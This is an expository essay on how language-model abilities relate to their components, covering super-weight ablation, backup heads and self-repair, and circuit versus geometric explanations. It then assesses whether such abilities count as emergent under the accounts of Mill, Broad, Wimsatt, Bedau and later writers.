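*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) later found similar weak points in many more models. The researchers ranked neurons by how strongly they reacted to noise in the input and switched them off in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In some of the 21 models, including one with 70 billion parameters, switching off three neurons was enough. When they asked that model for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 without the first neuron, 0.46 without the first two and 0.000005 without all three.

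The number of neurons that must be removed to ruin a model varies a lot, even between models of similar size. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found that removing five neurons ruined one model that handles images and text, while ruining another required removing at least 1,200.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models for which Yu and colleagues had located the super weights. In five other models, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect. Those models may still have critical components, since Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in activity, not by size. Qin and colleagues had also studied versions of two of those models and found four critical neurons in each.

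Whether a component counts as necessary can depend on the test. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the super weights from OLMo-7B, the model could no longer predict ordinary text, and its perplexity rose from about 10 to 42,000. But it still often chose the right answer to four-option science questions. Its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.5%, so it kept almost three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

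### Why a necessary part may not contain the ability

Removing a component shows that the system depends on it, but we need other evidence to find out what it contributes. A radio, for example, goes silent when we remove its fuse, even though the fuse doesn't select the station or turn the signal into sound.

The super weight in Llama-7B seems to be something the network needs in order to function, rather than a place where it stores knowledge. The weight produces one extremely large activation, whose size and position are the same for every prompt, so the activation can't carry information about what a particular prompt is asking. When Yu and colleagues set the weight to zero but restored this activation, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy.

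The errors also suggest that removing the super weight disrupts something like a general setting. The intact model completes "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold" at a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top guess is "the", at 9.0%. Across many prompts, the removal made common words and punctuation marks much more likely.

Subramanian and colleagues also tried to teach OLMo models to answer science questions by training only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights. Accuracy fell to chance. In OLMo-1B, training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%. The largest weights are therefore a poor place to add an ability. This doesn't prove that they contain none, because a weight that affects everything the model does is hard to adjust for one purpose even if it contains an ability.

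The forum post *Superweight Surgery* reports that a small trained patch recovered about 93% of the performance OLMo-1B lost when its super weight was removed. The patch did not simply relearn the missing weight. Most of the model's abilities must have survived the damage, because such a small patch could hardly have rebuilt them from scratch.

Swapping a component's activity for its activity on another input is often more informative than removing it. Replacing the model's representation of Texas with that of California changed its answer from one state capital to another. Removing a fuse can silence a radio, but no change to the fuse can make the radio play a different station. However, a component can pass the swapping test even if it only carries information computed elsewhere, just as connecting a loudspeaker cable to another radio changes the programme we hear.

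In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found neurons that may resemble such a cable. They asked four models whether simple factual statements were true. In each model, they set one or two neurons to the values they would take if the statement were changed from true to false, or the reverse. This removed 53 to 57% of the average logit gap between the right and wrong verdicts. These neurons carry information about the verdict, but the model may have compared the statement with its stored knowledge before they became active. To find out, we would have to trace where the neurons get their values.

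### Networks that compensate for missing parts

Removal can also make an important component look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit gap fell by only 5%, because eight other heads that had contributed little before now copied the name. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused this. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

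Dropout can't be the whole explanation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed individual attention layers, other layers compensated, even in models trained without dropout.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the name-copying circuit. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit gap of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component while the main components are working. They therefore measure each head's importance before and after removing the main components, and look for heads whose importance grows. Their method ranked a backup head above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the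 best method that examined only the intact model.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the compensation comes from components that were active all along, rather than from "backup" components that switch on only when another is removed. In the toy model, suppose one component writes (4, 0), a later component reads this and writes −½ times as much, (−2, 0), and the rest of the network writes (0, 1). The final vector is (2, 1). If we remove the first component, the second reads zero and writes zero, so the final vector becomes (0, 1). A's logit falls by only 2, although the missing component had added 4. The second component follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to repair half of the damage.

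To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues set the verdict neurons to a range of values and measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict. They describe the result with a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

λ is 1 when the verdict neurons have their normal value, −1 when they have the value for the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. The slope γ is negative for a component that opposes the neurons. In the toy example, the second component contributes −2 to A's logit when λ is 1 and 0 when λ is 0, so γ is −2 and "own" is 0. If a component switched on only when the neurons were severely disrupted, its contribution would stay constant until λ fell below some threshold.

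Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these components, but the researchers had chosen them because they were linked to words like "true" and "false". In the name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

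Some compensation may be more complicated. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from the context, one at a time, from Pythia 410M. Heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it, which fits the account of Ahmad and colleagues, while the contribution from backup heads grew. But blocking only the direct signal from the removed heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup heads' response, so at least part of it must depend on less direct routes through the network.

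Parts of undamaged models also often oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running vector. In five of seven model families, the cosine of the angle between the two additions was typically between −0.3 and −0.15. At −0.2, a layer that writes a vector of the same length as its predecessor's cancels a fifth of what the predecessor wrote. The pattern was absent early in training and appeared later. The next layer may therefore partly remove a feature found in one layer's output, so we can't judge a layer's importance from what it writes alone.

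Self-repair makes it harder to tell which components are necessary, but it doesn't make an ability a property of the whole network. Of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, three are name movers and eight are their backups. Removing only the name movers barely affects the model's performance, but removing all 11 heads does serious damage.

### How small an explanation can be

Whether a small set of components explains an ability depends partly on how we count. Wang and colleagues' circuit is 1.1% of the model if we count each head separately at each position in the sentence, but 18% if we count each head only once. Its 26 heads contain about 5 million weights. Attribution graphs need fewer units for a single answer, but those units come from a collection of 30 million and are parts of the substitute, not the original network.

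The scope of the ability matters even more. The name-copying circuit covers sentences built from 15 templates. Lindsey and colleagues found that even simple answers seem to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" to describe faithfully. This supports Singh's view for broad abilities such as writing or mathematics, though a better choice of units might shorten the explanation. For narrow tasks, a small set of components can explain the ability if we accept an approximate explanation.

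### How explanations by parts and by geometry fit together

A circuit can be described geometrically because its components pass information by writing to and reading from directions in the running vector. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the strength of a connection between two features by multiplying the first feature's activity by the inner product of its write vector and the second feature's read vector. If attention heads lie between the two features, the calculation includes their effect.

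Suppose a feature with activity 2 writes in the direction (1, 0.5), and a later feature reads the direction (1, 2). The inner product is 1×1 + 0.5×2 = 2, so the connection has strength 2×2 = 4. If we double the first entry of every hidden vector and halve the second, as in the earlier stretched model, the write vector becomes (2, 0.25), and the read vector must become (0.5, 4) to preserve the model's behaviour. The inner product is still 2, so the connection strength is still 4. Leaving normalisation aside, the connections in a circuit therefore don't depend on the choice between linearly equivalent descriptions, whereas most angles between hidden vectors do.

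The geometry of the weights can also help predict which parts interact. Without running the model, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the verdict neurons' write directions matched the read directions of later components. The closeness of the match had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the slopes they found by intervening. But it predicted the later components' ordinary effect on the verdict about as well, so it may reflect a component's general importance as much as its connection to the verdict neurons.

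Singh's arrangement leaves out the read and write directions, which belong to the weights. If we added them, the geometric account would include the circuit, and the remaining disagreement would be about which description is more useful.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a higher-level description is valuable when it predicts a system's behaviour without the details below it, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without tracking molecules. When backup heads replace the name movers, the final vector still favours "Mary", although different heads now produce that result. For someone who only wants to predict the answer, a rule about the direction of the final vector would therefore be a better description than a list of the heads involved, if the rule covered many sentences.

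The circuit is more useful for explaining why the model makes mistakes when "Mary" also occurs twice. The final vector points more towards "John" in that case, but we can't tell from its position that the model was ruling out repeated names. A rule about the geometry of earlier layers might also explain the mistakes if it described how the model represents repetition and how later layers use it. That description would have to include which directions the heads read and write, as the circuit does.

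## Classical emergence and how neural networks measure up

Singh calls a model's abilities "emergent in the classical sense" because they belong to the system and not to specific parts. This can be true even when removing a few attention heads destroys an ability, since no head has the ability alone. But most of the philosophers who introduced the idea of emergence required more than this. A language model meets some of their definitions and fails others, and a pocket calculator meets almost as many.

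### Effects that do not add up

The idea of emergence is older than the word. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill distinguished two ways in which causes act together. In the first, which he called the composition of causes, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. For example, if one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have gone if the forces had acted one after the other.

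Chemistry seemed different, because water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead isn't the sum of the tastes of its ingredients. Mill thought that in such cases some of the laws governing the separate causes stop holding and new "heteropathic" laws replace them. The same compound can still follow the additive pattern in other ways, since it weighs exactly as much as its elements. Mill hoped that chemists would find fixed rules connecting the new laws to the properties of the elements, which would make chemistry a deductive science.

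A single neuron can violate the composition of causes. Suppose it adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the output is 0, but if both are 1, the output is 1. The separate effects add up to 0, while the joint effect is 1. The neuron still follows the same formula every time, so no law has ceased to hold. Mill treated effects that don't add up and laws that change as one phenomenon, but a network can have the first without the second. Almost every network therefore has emergent properties if emergence only requires effects that don't add up, but no network does if it requires new laws.

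George Henry Lewes coined the term "emergent" in *Resultants and Emergents*, a passage from his *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875), though *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) dates the coinage to 1877. Lewes called an effect a resultant if we can trace it to its components, as we can trace a planet's orbit to two motions, and an emergent if we can't trace how each component contributed. By this definition, water is an emergent only until someone expresses its formation in a mathematical formula, so the label partly describes our knowledge.

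Lewes made an exception for "ideal constructions", in which we know every factor exactly. A trained network seems to qualify, because a file lists all its weights and we know the formula that combines them. But we usually can't see how each weight contributed to a sentence the network produces, and Lewes describes emergents in the same way. When Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer "Austin" back through features for Texas, they made that answer a little less emergent in this sense.

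### Broad's criterion

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, C. D. Broad developed this tradition most fully. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), he considers a whole made of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R. A characteristic property of the whole is emergent if no one could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes with other arrangements.

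Broad accepted that the parts determine the whole, so that silver and chlorine in the same arrangement always produce a substance with the properties of silver chloride. But as far as anyone knew in 1925, no general law let chemists work out those properties from the properties of silver, chlorine and their other compounds, so they had to examine a sample. Quantum chemistry later supplied much of the missing theory, and interest in this kind of emergence declined.

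The clause about other arrangements matters because knowledge of the separate parts is never enough to predict what the whole will do. Two taps may deliver less water together than the sum of what each delivers alone, since one pipe may feed both. We also need a rule for combining the parts, and we learn such rules by studying other wholes. We have these rules for clocks, so someone who knows mechanics and is told how a clock's parts fit together can predict what it will do, even if they have never seen one. Broad therefore gave artificial machines as the most obvious examples of things whose behaviour is not emergent.

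A trained network is like the clock in this respect. Its parts are weights and neurons, and the rules for combining them are addition, multiplication and a few simple functions. We can learn these rules from other networks, and most of them from school mathematics, and then calculate the output of a network we have never seen. We calculated the toy model's probabilities by hand, and a real model needs vastly more arithmetic of the same kind.

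Broad's criterion for emergence doesn't depend on how much arithmetic a deduction takes. He admitted that deducing an element's chemistry from its atomic structure might be hopelessly difficult in practice, but he called this a "trivial qualification" and imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could do it. For a language model, a computer carries out the deduction every time the model writes a token, so the model's outputs are not emergent by his criterion.

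Singh's sense of emergence is weaker than Broad's. Broad requires that members of a higher level of organisation have properties found in nothing at the level below, and that no one can deduce these properties using laws that already hold at lower levels. Singh requires only the first, so emergent properties in his sense are systemic properties, which a whole has and none of its parts has alone. For example, a calculator can multiply and a clock can keep time, although none of their parts can do so alone.

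Singh is therefore right that a model's abilities are systemic, but we learn little about the model from this. Almost anything whose parts must work together has systemic properties, including the machines Broad used as examples of systems without emergence.

### Whether deducing the outputs is enough

A defender of Singh could reply that the archangel might calculate every token a model would produce and still not deduce that the model can reason, because the word "reason" does not appear in the arithmetic.

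Mechanics predicts the angles of a clock's hands, but "telling the time" is not a term in mechanics. To deduce that the clock tells the time, we need a definition, such as that a clock tells the time if its hands reliably match the hour. Philosophers of science usually allow such definitions in a reduction. Butterfield, in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, takes reduction to be deduction with the help of appropriate definitions. Adding a definition specifies how we use a word and doesn't introduce a new law of nature.

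Suppose we say that a model can reason if, with a given decoding procedure, it reliably draws correct conclusions in a stated range of unfamiliar problems. The archangel could calculate the model's answers to all of them and count the correct ones. The range might be enormous, but it is finite if the problems have a maximum length. If we also require the model to reach its answers in the right way, the archangel could inspect the hidden vectors, which are part of the same calculation. People will disagree about the definition, and knowing everything about the network would not settle the matter, because they disagree about what to call reasoning.

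The reply would be stronger if reasoning involved something that no description of outputs and internal steps could capture. Broad's archangel, for example, could deduce from ammonia's structure that it dissolves readily in water, and even how it affects the nose and nerves, but not what it smells like. If reasoning required conscious experience, deducing it from the weights might fail for the same reason. Singh's argument doesn't support this version of the reply, because it concerns only the knowledge and skills a model expresses in its decoding walks.

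### Wimsatt's four tests

Scientists often use "emergent" for any property that depends on how a system's parts are organised. Wimsatt defends this use in *Aggregativity* (1997) and points out that it is compatible with reduction. He treats emergence as the failure of aggregativity, where aggregativity means that a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts.

The mass of a heap of sand is aggregative. It passes four tests:

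- **Exchanging parts:** swapping two grains makes no difference.
- **Changing their number:** adding a grain changes only the amount.
- **Regrouping them:** weighing the heap in two portions gives the same total.
- **Absence of interaction:** no grain affects how much another contributes.

The number of weights in a network passes all four tests too, but the network's abilities do not. A network with two neurons shows how they fail. Its inputs x and y are 1 when a switch is on and 0 when it is off, and it has to detect when exactly one switch is on. One neuron counts the switches that are on, c = x + y. The other responds only when both are on, b = max(0, x + y − 1). The output is c − 2b, and we read anything above ½ as "yes".

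| Switches on | c | b | Output, c − 2b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

If we swap the neurons but leave the output weights in place, the output becomes b − 2c, which is never above ½, so the network's answer is always "no". (Moving each neuron together with its connections only relabels the neurons, so the output stays the same.) If we remove b, the network still counts switches but gives the wrong answer, "yes", when both are on.

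Regrouping fails as well. On its own, c gives the right answer for three of the four switch settings, and −2b, which always gives "no", is right for two. Together they are right for all four, but we couldn't have worked that out from their separate scores. The values of c and −2b do add up to the output, so a property can be aggregative at one point in a network while the ability that depends on it isn't. The inputs also interact, because turning on x raises the output by 1 if y is off and lowers it by 1 if y is on.

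Language models fail the tests for similar reasons. An attention head works on the output of earlier heads, so we can't usually swap it with a head in another layer, and its contribution depends on the rest of the network. An ability that fails the tests can still be explained. We derived the small network's ability completely from two formulas, and a calculator fails the tests in the same way.

Measuring how badly an ability fails each test would tell us more than calling it emergent. Wimsatt notes that a system can meet the conditions to different extents, and that the result depends on how we divide it into parts. Suppose three models answer a question independently and vote, and each is right 70% of the time. Swapping two of them makes no difference, and they don't interact before the vote. Yet the majority is right 78.4% of the time, so their accuracies don't just add up. An ability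 for which many attention heads can substitute for one another lies between this vote and the network with two neurons.

### A memory spread over every connection

John Hopfield provided the best early case of this kind in a neural network. Havlík (2025) recounts in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that Hopfield noted in 1982 that large numbers of simple elements produce collective effects such as magnetic domains and vortices in fluids. Hopfield asked whether large numbers of simple neurons might similarly produce useful computation, such as stable memory. Berti and colleagues trace the idea of emergent abilities in neural networks to this work.

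In a common version of Hopfield's network, each neuron has the value 1 or −1 and connects to all the others. To store a pattern, we give each pair of neurons a connection of 1 if their values in the pattern are the same and −1 if they differ. To recall it, we start from a damaged copy and update one neuron at a time. To update a neuron, we multiply each of the other neurons' values by its connection to the neuron and add up the results. The neuron becomes 1 if the sum is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and stays the same if it is zero.

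Suppose the stored pattern is (1, 1, −1, −1, 1) and the damaged copy is (−1, −1, −1, −1, 1), with the first two values wrong. The first neuron's connections to the others are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so its sum is −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2, and it changes to 1. The second neuron's sum is now 4, so it also changes to 1. The network has recovered the pattern, and further updates leave it unchanged.

Hopfield explained why such a network settles down by assigning an energy to each of its states:

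E = −(sum over all pairs of neurons of connection × value × value)

In the example, the energy falls from 2 to −2 and then to −10. Because the connection between two neurons is the same in both directions, every change of value lowers the energy. The network has only finitely many states, so it eventually stops in one where no single change would lower the energy. To store several patterns, we add up the connections that each would need. If the network is large and the patterns are few and different enough, it can recover each pattern from a damaged copy, although no neuron or connection belongs to one memory alone.

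This memory is a systemic property, and it fails Wimsatt's tests because the neurons correct one another. It is a useful example because we also know how the parts produce it. Anyone who knows the connections and the updating rule can deduce the memory, so it isn't emergent by Broad's criterion. For the five-neuron network, we can even predict the result without running it. If at least three values match the stored pattern, the network recovers the pattern. Otherwise, it settles on the pattern's mirror image, with every sign reversed.

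Hopfield's network shows that collective computation in a neural network can be real, useful and fully explained. It doesn't show that a language model's abilities arise in a similar way. A transformer passes each vector through a fixed number of layers, whereas Hopfield's network keeps updating its neurons until they settle.

### Abilities that only running the network reveals

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) looked for a definition of emergence that would suit the sciences of complex systems, including the study of neural networks. He describes a system by the states of its parts, a rule for how these states change, and any external conditions that affect them. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulating the system, which means applying the rule repeatedly.

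Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. A five-cell pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so we can work out without a simulation that it will move 1,000 cells in 4,000 steps on an otherwise empty grid. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly and produces gliders. The only way Bedau knew to find out whether it would grow forever was to let it run. Even a perfect calculator would have to go through the steps, though it could do so faster.

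Running a language model counts as simulation in this sense. The hidden vectors are the states of the parts, and the layers and decoding procedure supply the rule. The prompt is an external condition, and so is each random draw, because Bedau treats chance events as external conditions. Havlík prefers the term "realisation" because a copy of a model on another computer performs the same calculation as the original, whereas a simulated storm is not a storm and leaves out most of its details.

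Whether a shortcut exists is a harder question, and the answer depends on what we want to derive. If every layer were a linear map, we could merge them all into one, and 93 layers would take no more work than one. Nonlinear functions prevent this shortcut but not all others. In the toy example where each layer reverses the vector it receives, we can tell without calculating any layer that a stack of 1,000 would return the original vector. Real models also allow some approximate shortcuts, such as Lombardo and colleagues' correction, which sometimes finds the model's top token after the first layer.

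An ability is a pattern across many texts, so we need Bedau's extension of his definition to laws. A law is weakly emergent if deriving it takes simulations from many starting points. "This model correctly adds any two numbers from 10 to 99" is such a law. There are 8,100 ordered pairs, and we could run the model on all of them. A shortcut would be a proof from the weights that covers all the pairs at once. Engineers can give such a proof for a calculator by reasoning about its circuits, so a calculator's ability to add isn't weakly emergent. Unlike the systemic sense and Wimsatt's, this definition could separate language models from calculators.

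We don't know whether the abilities of large language models are weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Evaluators find out what large models can do by running them, and no one can prove from a large model's weights that it is good at mathematics. But Bedau's definition requires that no shorter derivation exist, and one could exist without anyone having found it. A complete account of the features that Lindsey and colleagues found for addition, for example, might lead to a short proof that the model can add. To establish that an ability is weakly emergent, we would have to rule out every such shortcut, which is much harder than searching for one without success.

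Bedau also mentions looser versions, such as one in which a shortcut exists but has far more steps than anyone could grasp. Many abilities of language models would probably qualify, but the label would then depend on human limits. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that critics such as Wilson consider weak emergence to be only about our knowledge. This seems right for the looser version but less convincing for the strict one, since even a being with unlimited knowledge would have no shortcut if none existed.

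### What strong emergence would require

The philosopher David Chalmers uses "strong emergence" for a far more demanding idea. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, the physical facts produce a strongly emergent feature only because additional laws of nature connect the two. With different laws, the same physical facts could exist without that feature.

If we define a model's abilities by what it writes, they leave no room for strong emergence. The weights, the arithmetic and the input text determine the next-token probabilities, which together with the decoding procedure determine how likely each continuation is. For an ability to be strongly emergent, a network would have to do something its arithmetic doesn't account for. In the toy model, the final vector (2, 1) gives A a logit of 2. Suppose a large network had the same final vector and token vectors but gave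 A a logit of 2.3, and neither rounding nor a hardware fault could explain the difference. If the discrepancy followed a law that applied only to large networks, it would be evidence of a new power of the whole.

We could look for such a power by running the same weights on different kinds of computer and comparing the results with a slower, more exact calculation, but we have no reason to expect to find one. Bedau finds such powers "uncomfortably like magic". Brian McLaughlin, quoted in the encyclopedia, says there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for new fundamental powers of this kind anywhere in nature, though defenders of strong emergence disagree.

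Conscious experience is the most common candidate for strong emergence. Some philosophers believe that physical processes produce experience but that experience has no effects. If a neural network had experience of this kind, it would write the same texts as an otherwise identical network without experience. Its ability to add or translate would not be strongly emergent, even if its experience were.

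### Whether nonlinearity and complexity make abilities irreducible

Havlík argues that the abilities of neural networks are emergent, like properties that arise from interacting parts in physics, chemistry and biology, and that we can't reduce these abilities to the behaviour of individual neurons. He considers definitions based on sudden jumps in performance too superficial because they ignore what happens inside the network.

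Havlík starts from facts that are hard to dispute. Each neuron performs a simple operation, no single neuron can recognise a cat or translate a sentence, and training spreads such abilities over many weights. He then appeals to the networks' nonlinearity, their sensitivity to small changes and the lack of any "analytical way" to infer the behaviour of the whole from that of the neurons. He concludes that the properties of the whole can't be deduced from the neurons, even in principle.

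Nonlinearity matters, but it doesn't prevent deduction. Without it, a network with many layers could do no more than a network with one, and no network could solve the problem of the two switches. Yet the network that solves this problem is nonlinear, and we can calculate everything it does in a few lines. A calculator's logic circuits are nonlinear too. A circuit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 violates Mill's composition of causes, just as our neuron did.

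As evidence of sensitivity, Havlík cites Summers and Dinneen, who found in 2021 that changing a single weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ before training can have the same effect as choosing all the starting weights afresh. He compares this to the butterfly effect in weather, but the result concerns only training. Once training is over, the weights are fixed and we can read them from a file, whereas no one can measure every movement of the air. A computer can also store the starting weights exactly, so we can repeat the training if we record the order of the data and of the arithmetic operations.

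The finding is also limited evidence about abilities. Networks trained from different starting weights usually end up with different weights but similar performance, as Nielsen and colleagues' two image classifiers did. So even when a tiny change makes two networks differ as much as two ordinary training runs do, their abilities may be much the same. In trained models, small changes often matter little. Llama-7B, for example, worked almost as well without 7,000 of its large weights, though not without its super weight.

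The lack of an "analytical way" could mean that there is no convenient formula or that no deduction is possible at all. A result can be deducible without a convenient formula. For example, we can prove that there are 25 primes below 100 by checking each number in turn, even if no formula would give the answer faster. A network's output follows from its weights in the same way that the number of primes follows from arithmetic. Broad's trivial qualification refers to the difficulty of such calculations.

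Havlík adds that we can't infer the behaviour of individual neurons from a network's abilities either, and suggests that the two levels are "symmetrically irreducible". But inference can work in one direction and not the other. Two numbers determine their sum, but if we know only that the sum is 12, we can't tell whether they are 5 and 7 or 4 and 8. Many different networks can likewise share an ability, so we shouldn't expect to infer the behaviour of individual neurons from it.

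Havlík also uses Bedau's comparison with cellular automata such as the Game of Life, and hypothesizes that we can find out a network's abilities only by letting them develop in training. This may be true, but it doesn't support the stronger conclusion. By definition, we can derive a weakly emergent property from the parts, even if only by going through every step, so abilities that are weakly emergent in Bedau's sense are also deducible in Broad's sense.

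Havlík also draws a comparison with thermodynamics, the physics of heat. Philosophers still dispute whether its laws can be derived entirely from the motions of molecules, since the usual derivations rely on approximations and on quantities taken from experiments. Havlík infers that the same difficulty probably exists wherever a whole has laws of its own. But we can calculate a network's output without taking any quantities from experiments on the whole network. A general law about which abilities networks acquire might well require such quantities, so the comparison is more plausible for laws of that kind.

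Part of Havlík's case survives these objections. Developers know the rules of training and can inspect every weight, but they can't reliably predict which abilities a particular model will acquire from its data. Havlík calls this "creation without understanding". This gap in our knowledge is important, and it resembles emergence as Lewes described it, which lasts only until someone finds the formula. Chemists in 1925 couldn't calculate the properties of silver chloride either, but a better theory later made that possible.

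## Emergence as a jump with scale and as a simpler description

In machine learning, "emergent" usually describes abilities that developers couldn't predict from smaller models' results. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the word in this sense for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Performance stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance. Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities.

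### How the scoring can create a jump

A standard example is three-digit addition. Krakauer and colleagues cite scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected that such jumps can come from the way researchers score the answers. A test that requires an exact match gives a model no credit for getting three digits out of four right. Suppose every sum has four digits and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. The probability of a correct answer is then the fourth power of the probability for one digit, so we can work backwards from the scores:

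| Parameters | Whole answer right | Each digit right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

Between the first two models, the score for whole answers rises by about 6 points per doubling in model size, and the score for single digits by about 19. Between the last two, the rates are about 19 and 11 points. The same results therefore show progress speeding up by one measure and slowing down by the other. This suggests that nothing sudden has to happen inside the models, although the jump is still real for someone who needs correct sums, since a model that gets half the digits right is useless to them.

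Zhengxiao Du and colleagues replied in 2024 that the relevant variable is a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rather than its size. On some benchmarks, models of different sizes all stayed near chance until their loss fell below about the same threshold, even with smoother scoring. Berti and colleagues note that the link between loss and abilities can fail when the test material differs from the training data.

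*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. For example, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measured the difference between the log probabilities a model assigned to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. This measure is continuous, yet for most of the grammatical phenomena tested, it rose during the same part of training as accuracy. The model improved on different phenomena at different times, while its overall training loss fell smoothly.

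Averages can also hide jumps. Berti and colleagues report that training runs differing only in their random starting point can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. If one run in ten has the ability at one model size, four in ten at the next and eight in ten at the one after that, the average rises gradually even though no single run has partial ability.

Induction heads are the best-known case in which a jump in behaviour accompanies a change inside the model. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current passage and predict the same continuation, so if a text contains A B C and later A B, they predict C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes models in which these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same period the models became much better at using long contexts, although the overall loss showed only a small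 bump. Researchers then changed the design of one-layer models so that induction heads could form, and the models gained an ability that one-layer models otherwise never develop.

Even here, the parts may change gradually. In some controlled settings, many heads slowly become more like induction heads, and their combined contributions produce the sharp change. According to the survey, it is an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

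### Why a jump concerns a series of models

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines emergence relative to a sequence of models and a chosen measure. By this definition, we can't tell whether an ability is emergent by examining only the model that has it. The 175-billion-parameter model's ability to add counts as emergent because the smaller models in the sequence scored 1% and 8%. If they had scored 60% and 70%, the ability would not count as emergent, even though it and the model's hidden vectors would be the same.

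Evidence of a jump therefore doesn't support Singh's claim that abilities lie in the arrangement of one model's vectors. The claim doesn't depend on a jump either, because Singh's argument applies equally to an ability that improves steadily with size.

### Fluids and the five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues think this usage has little to do with emergence as other sciences understand it. For them, emergence requires a coarse-graining, in which a few summary variables replace many detailed ones and still predict what the system does. The summary must also "screen off" the details, meaning that once you know the summary variables, learning the details adds almost nothing to the prediction.

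Fluids are their main example. Describing a glass of water molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of nearly 10²⁵ molecules. Fluid dynamics instead uses bulk quantities such as pressure. If two glasses have the same density, pressure, temperature and flow at every point, the water in them will then flow the same way, even though the molecules are arranged differently. The bulk description doesn't have to appear suddenly.

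They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more components produces a new organisation that has a short description.
- **Criticality:** a rapid change, like water freezing, produces such an organisation.
- **Compression:** the system itself uses a compressed representation to work better or more efficiently.
- **Novel bases:** the system develops a small "alphabet" of building blocks for encoding regularities.
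- **Generalisation:** what the system acquires for one task also works on different tasks.

Since "at least some" could mean only one or two, the main requirement is a predictive coarse-graining. A system can meet this requirement even if we can deduce everything it does. For example, Krakauer and colleagues include the kind of memory Hopfield described, whose behaviour we can calculate from its connections. Their sense of emergence therefore differs from Broad's, which rules out such a deduction.

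### Systems that take in knowledge

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two ways complex properties arise. In "knowledge-out" systems, many simple parts follow simple rules and produce something complex. For example, a quartz crystal generates a voltage when we squeeze it, although nobody designed or selected its atoms for this purpose. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, the complexity comes largely from the environment, and learning or evolution adjusts the parts individually.

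They demand more evidence for emergence in knowledge-in systems because training might have put the behaviour in piece by piece. Suppose two models correctly add every pair of numbers from 10 to 99. One has memorised all 8,100 answers, while the other adds the digits and carries. Only the second has a few internal variables, such as the carry, that explain its answers to all the pairs. Both models give the same answers, so we have to look inside them to tell which is which.

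Their treatment of engineered systems is less convincing. They accept that software also screens off the details of the hardware, but say people rarely call it emergent because engineers designed it to behave as it does. They add that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training "programmed" it. But if an engineer wrote by hand exactly the weights that training had produced in another network, the same summary variables would predict both networks equally well. Calling only one of them emergent would describe its history, not how it works. The coarse-graining test avoids this problem because it depends only on the network itself.

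They consider the evidence for emergence in language models provocative but incomplete. Researchers who point to sudden improvements, or to abilities that no one trained for, would have to show that these abilities are general, absent from simpler models and unexpected given the training data. They would also have to rule out memorisation and other shortcuts.

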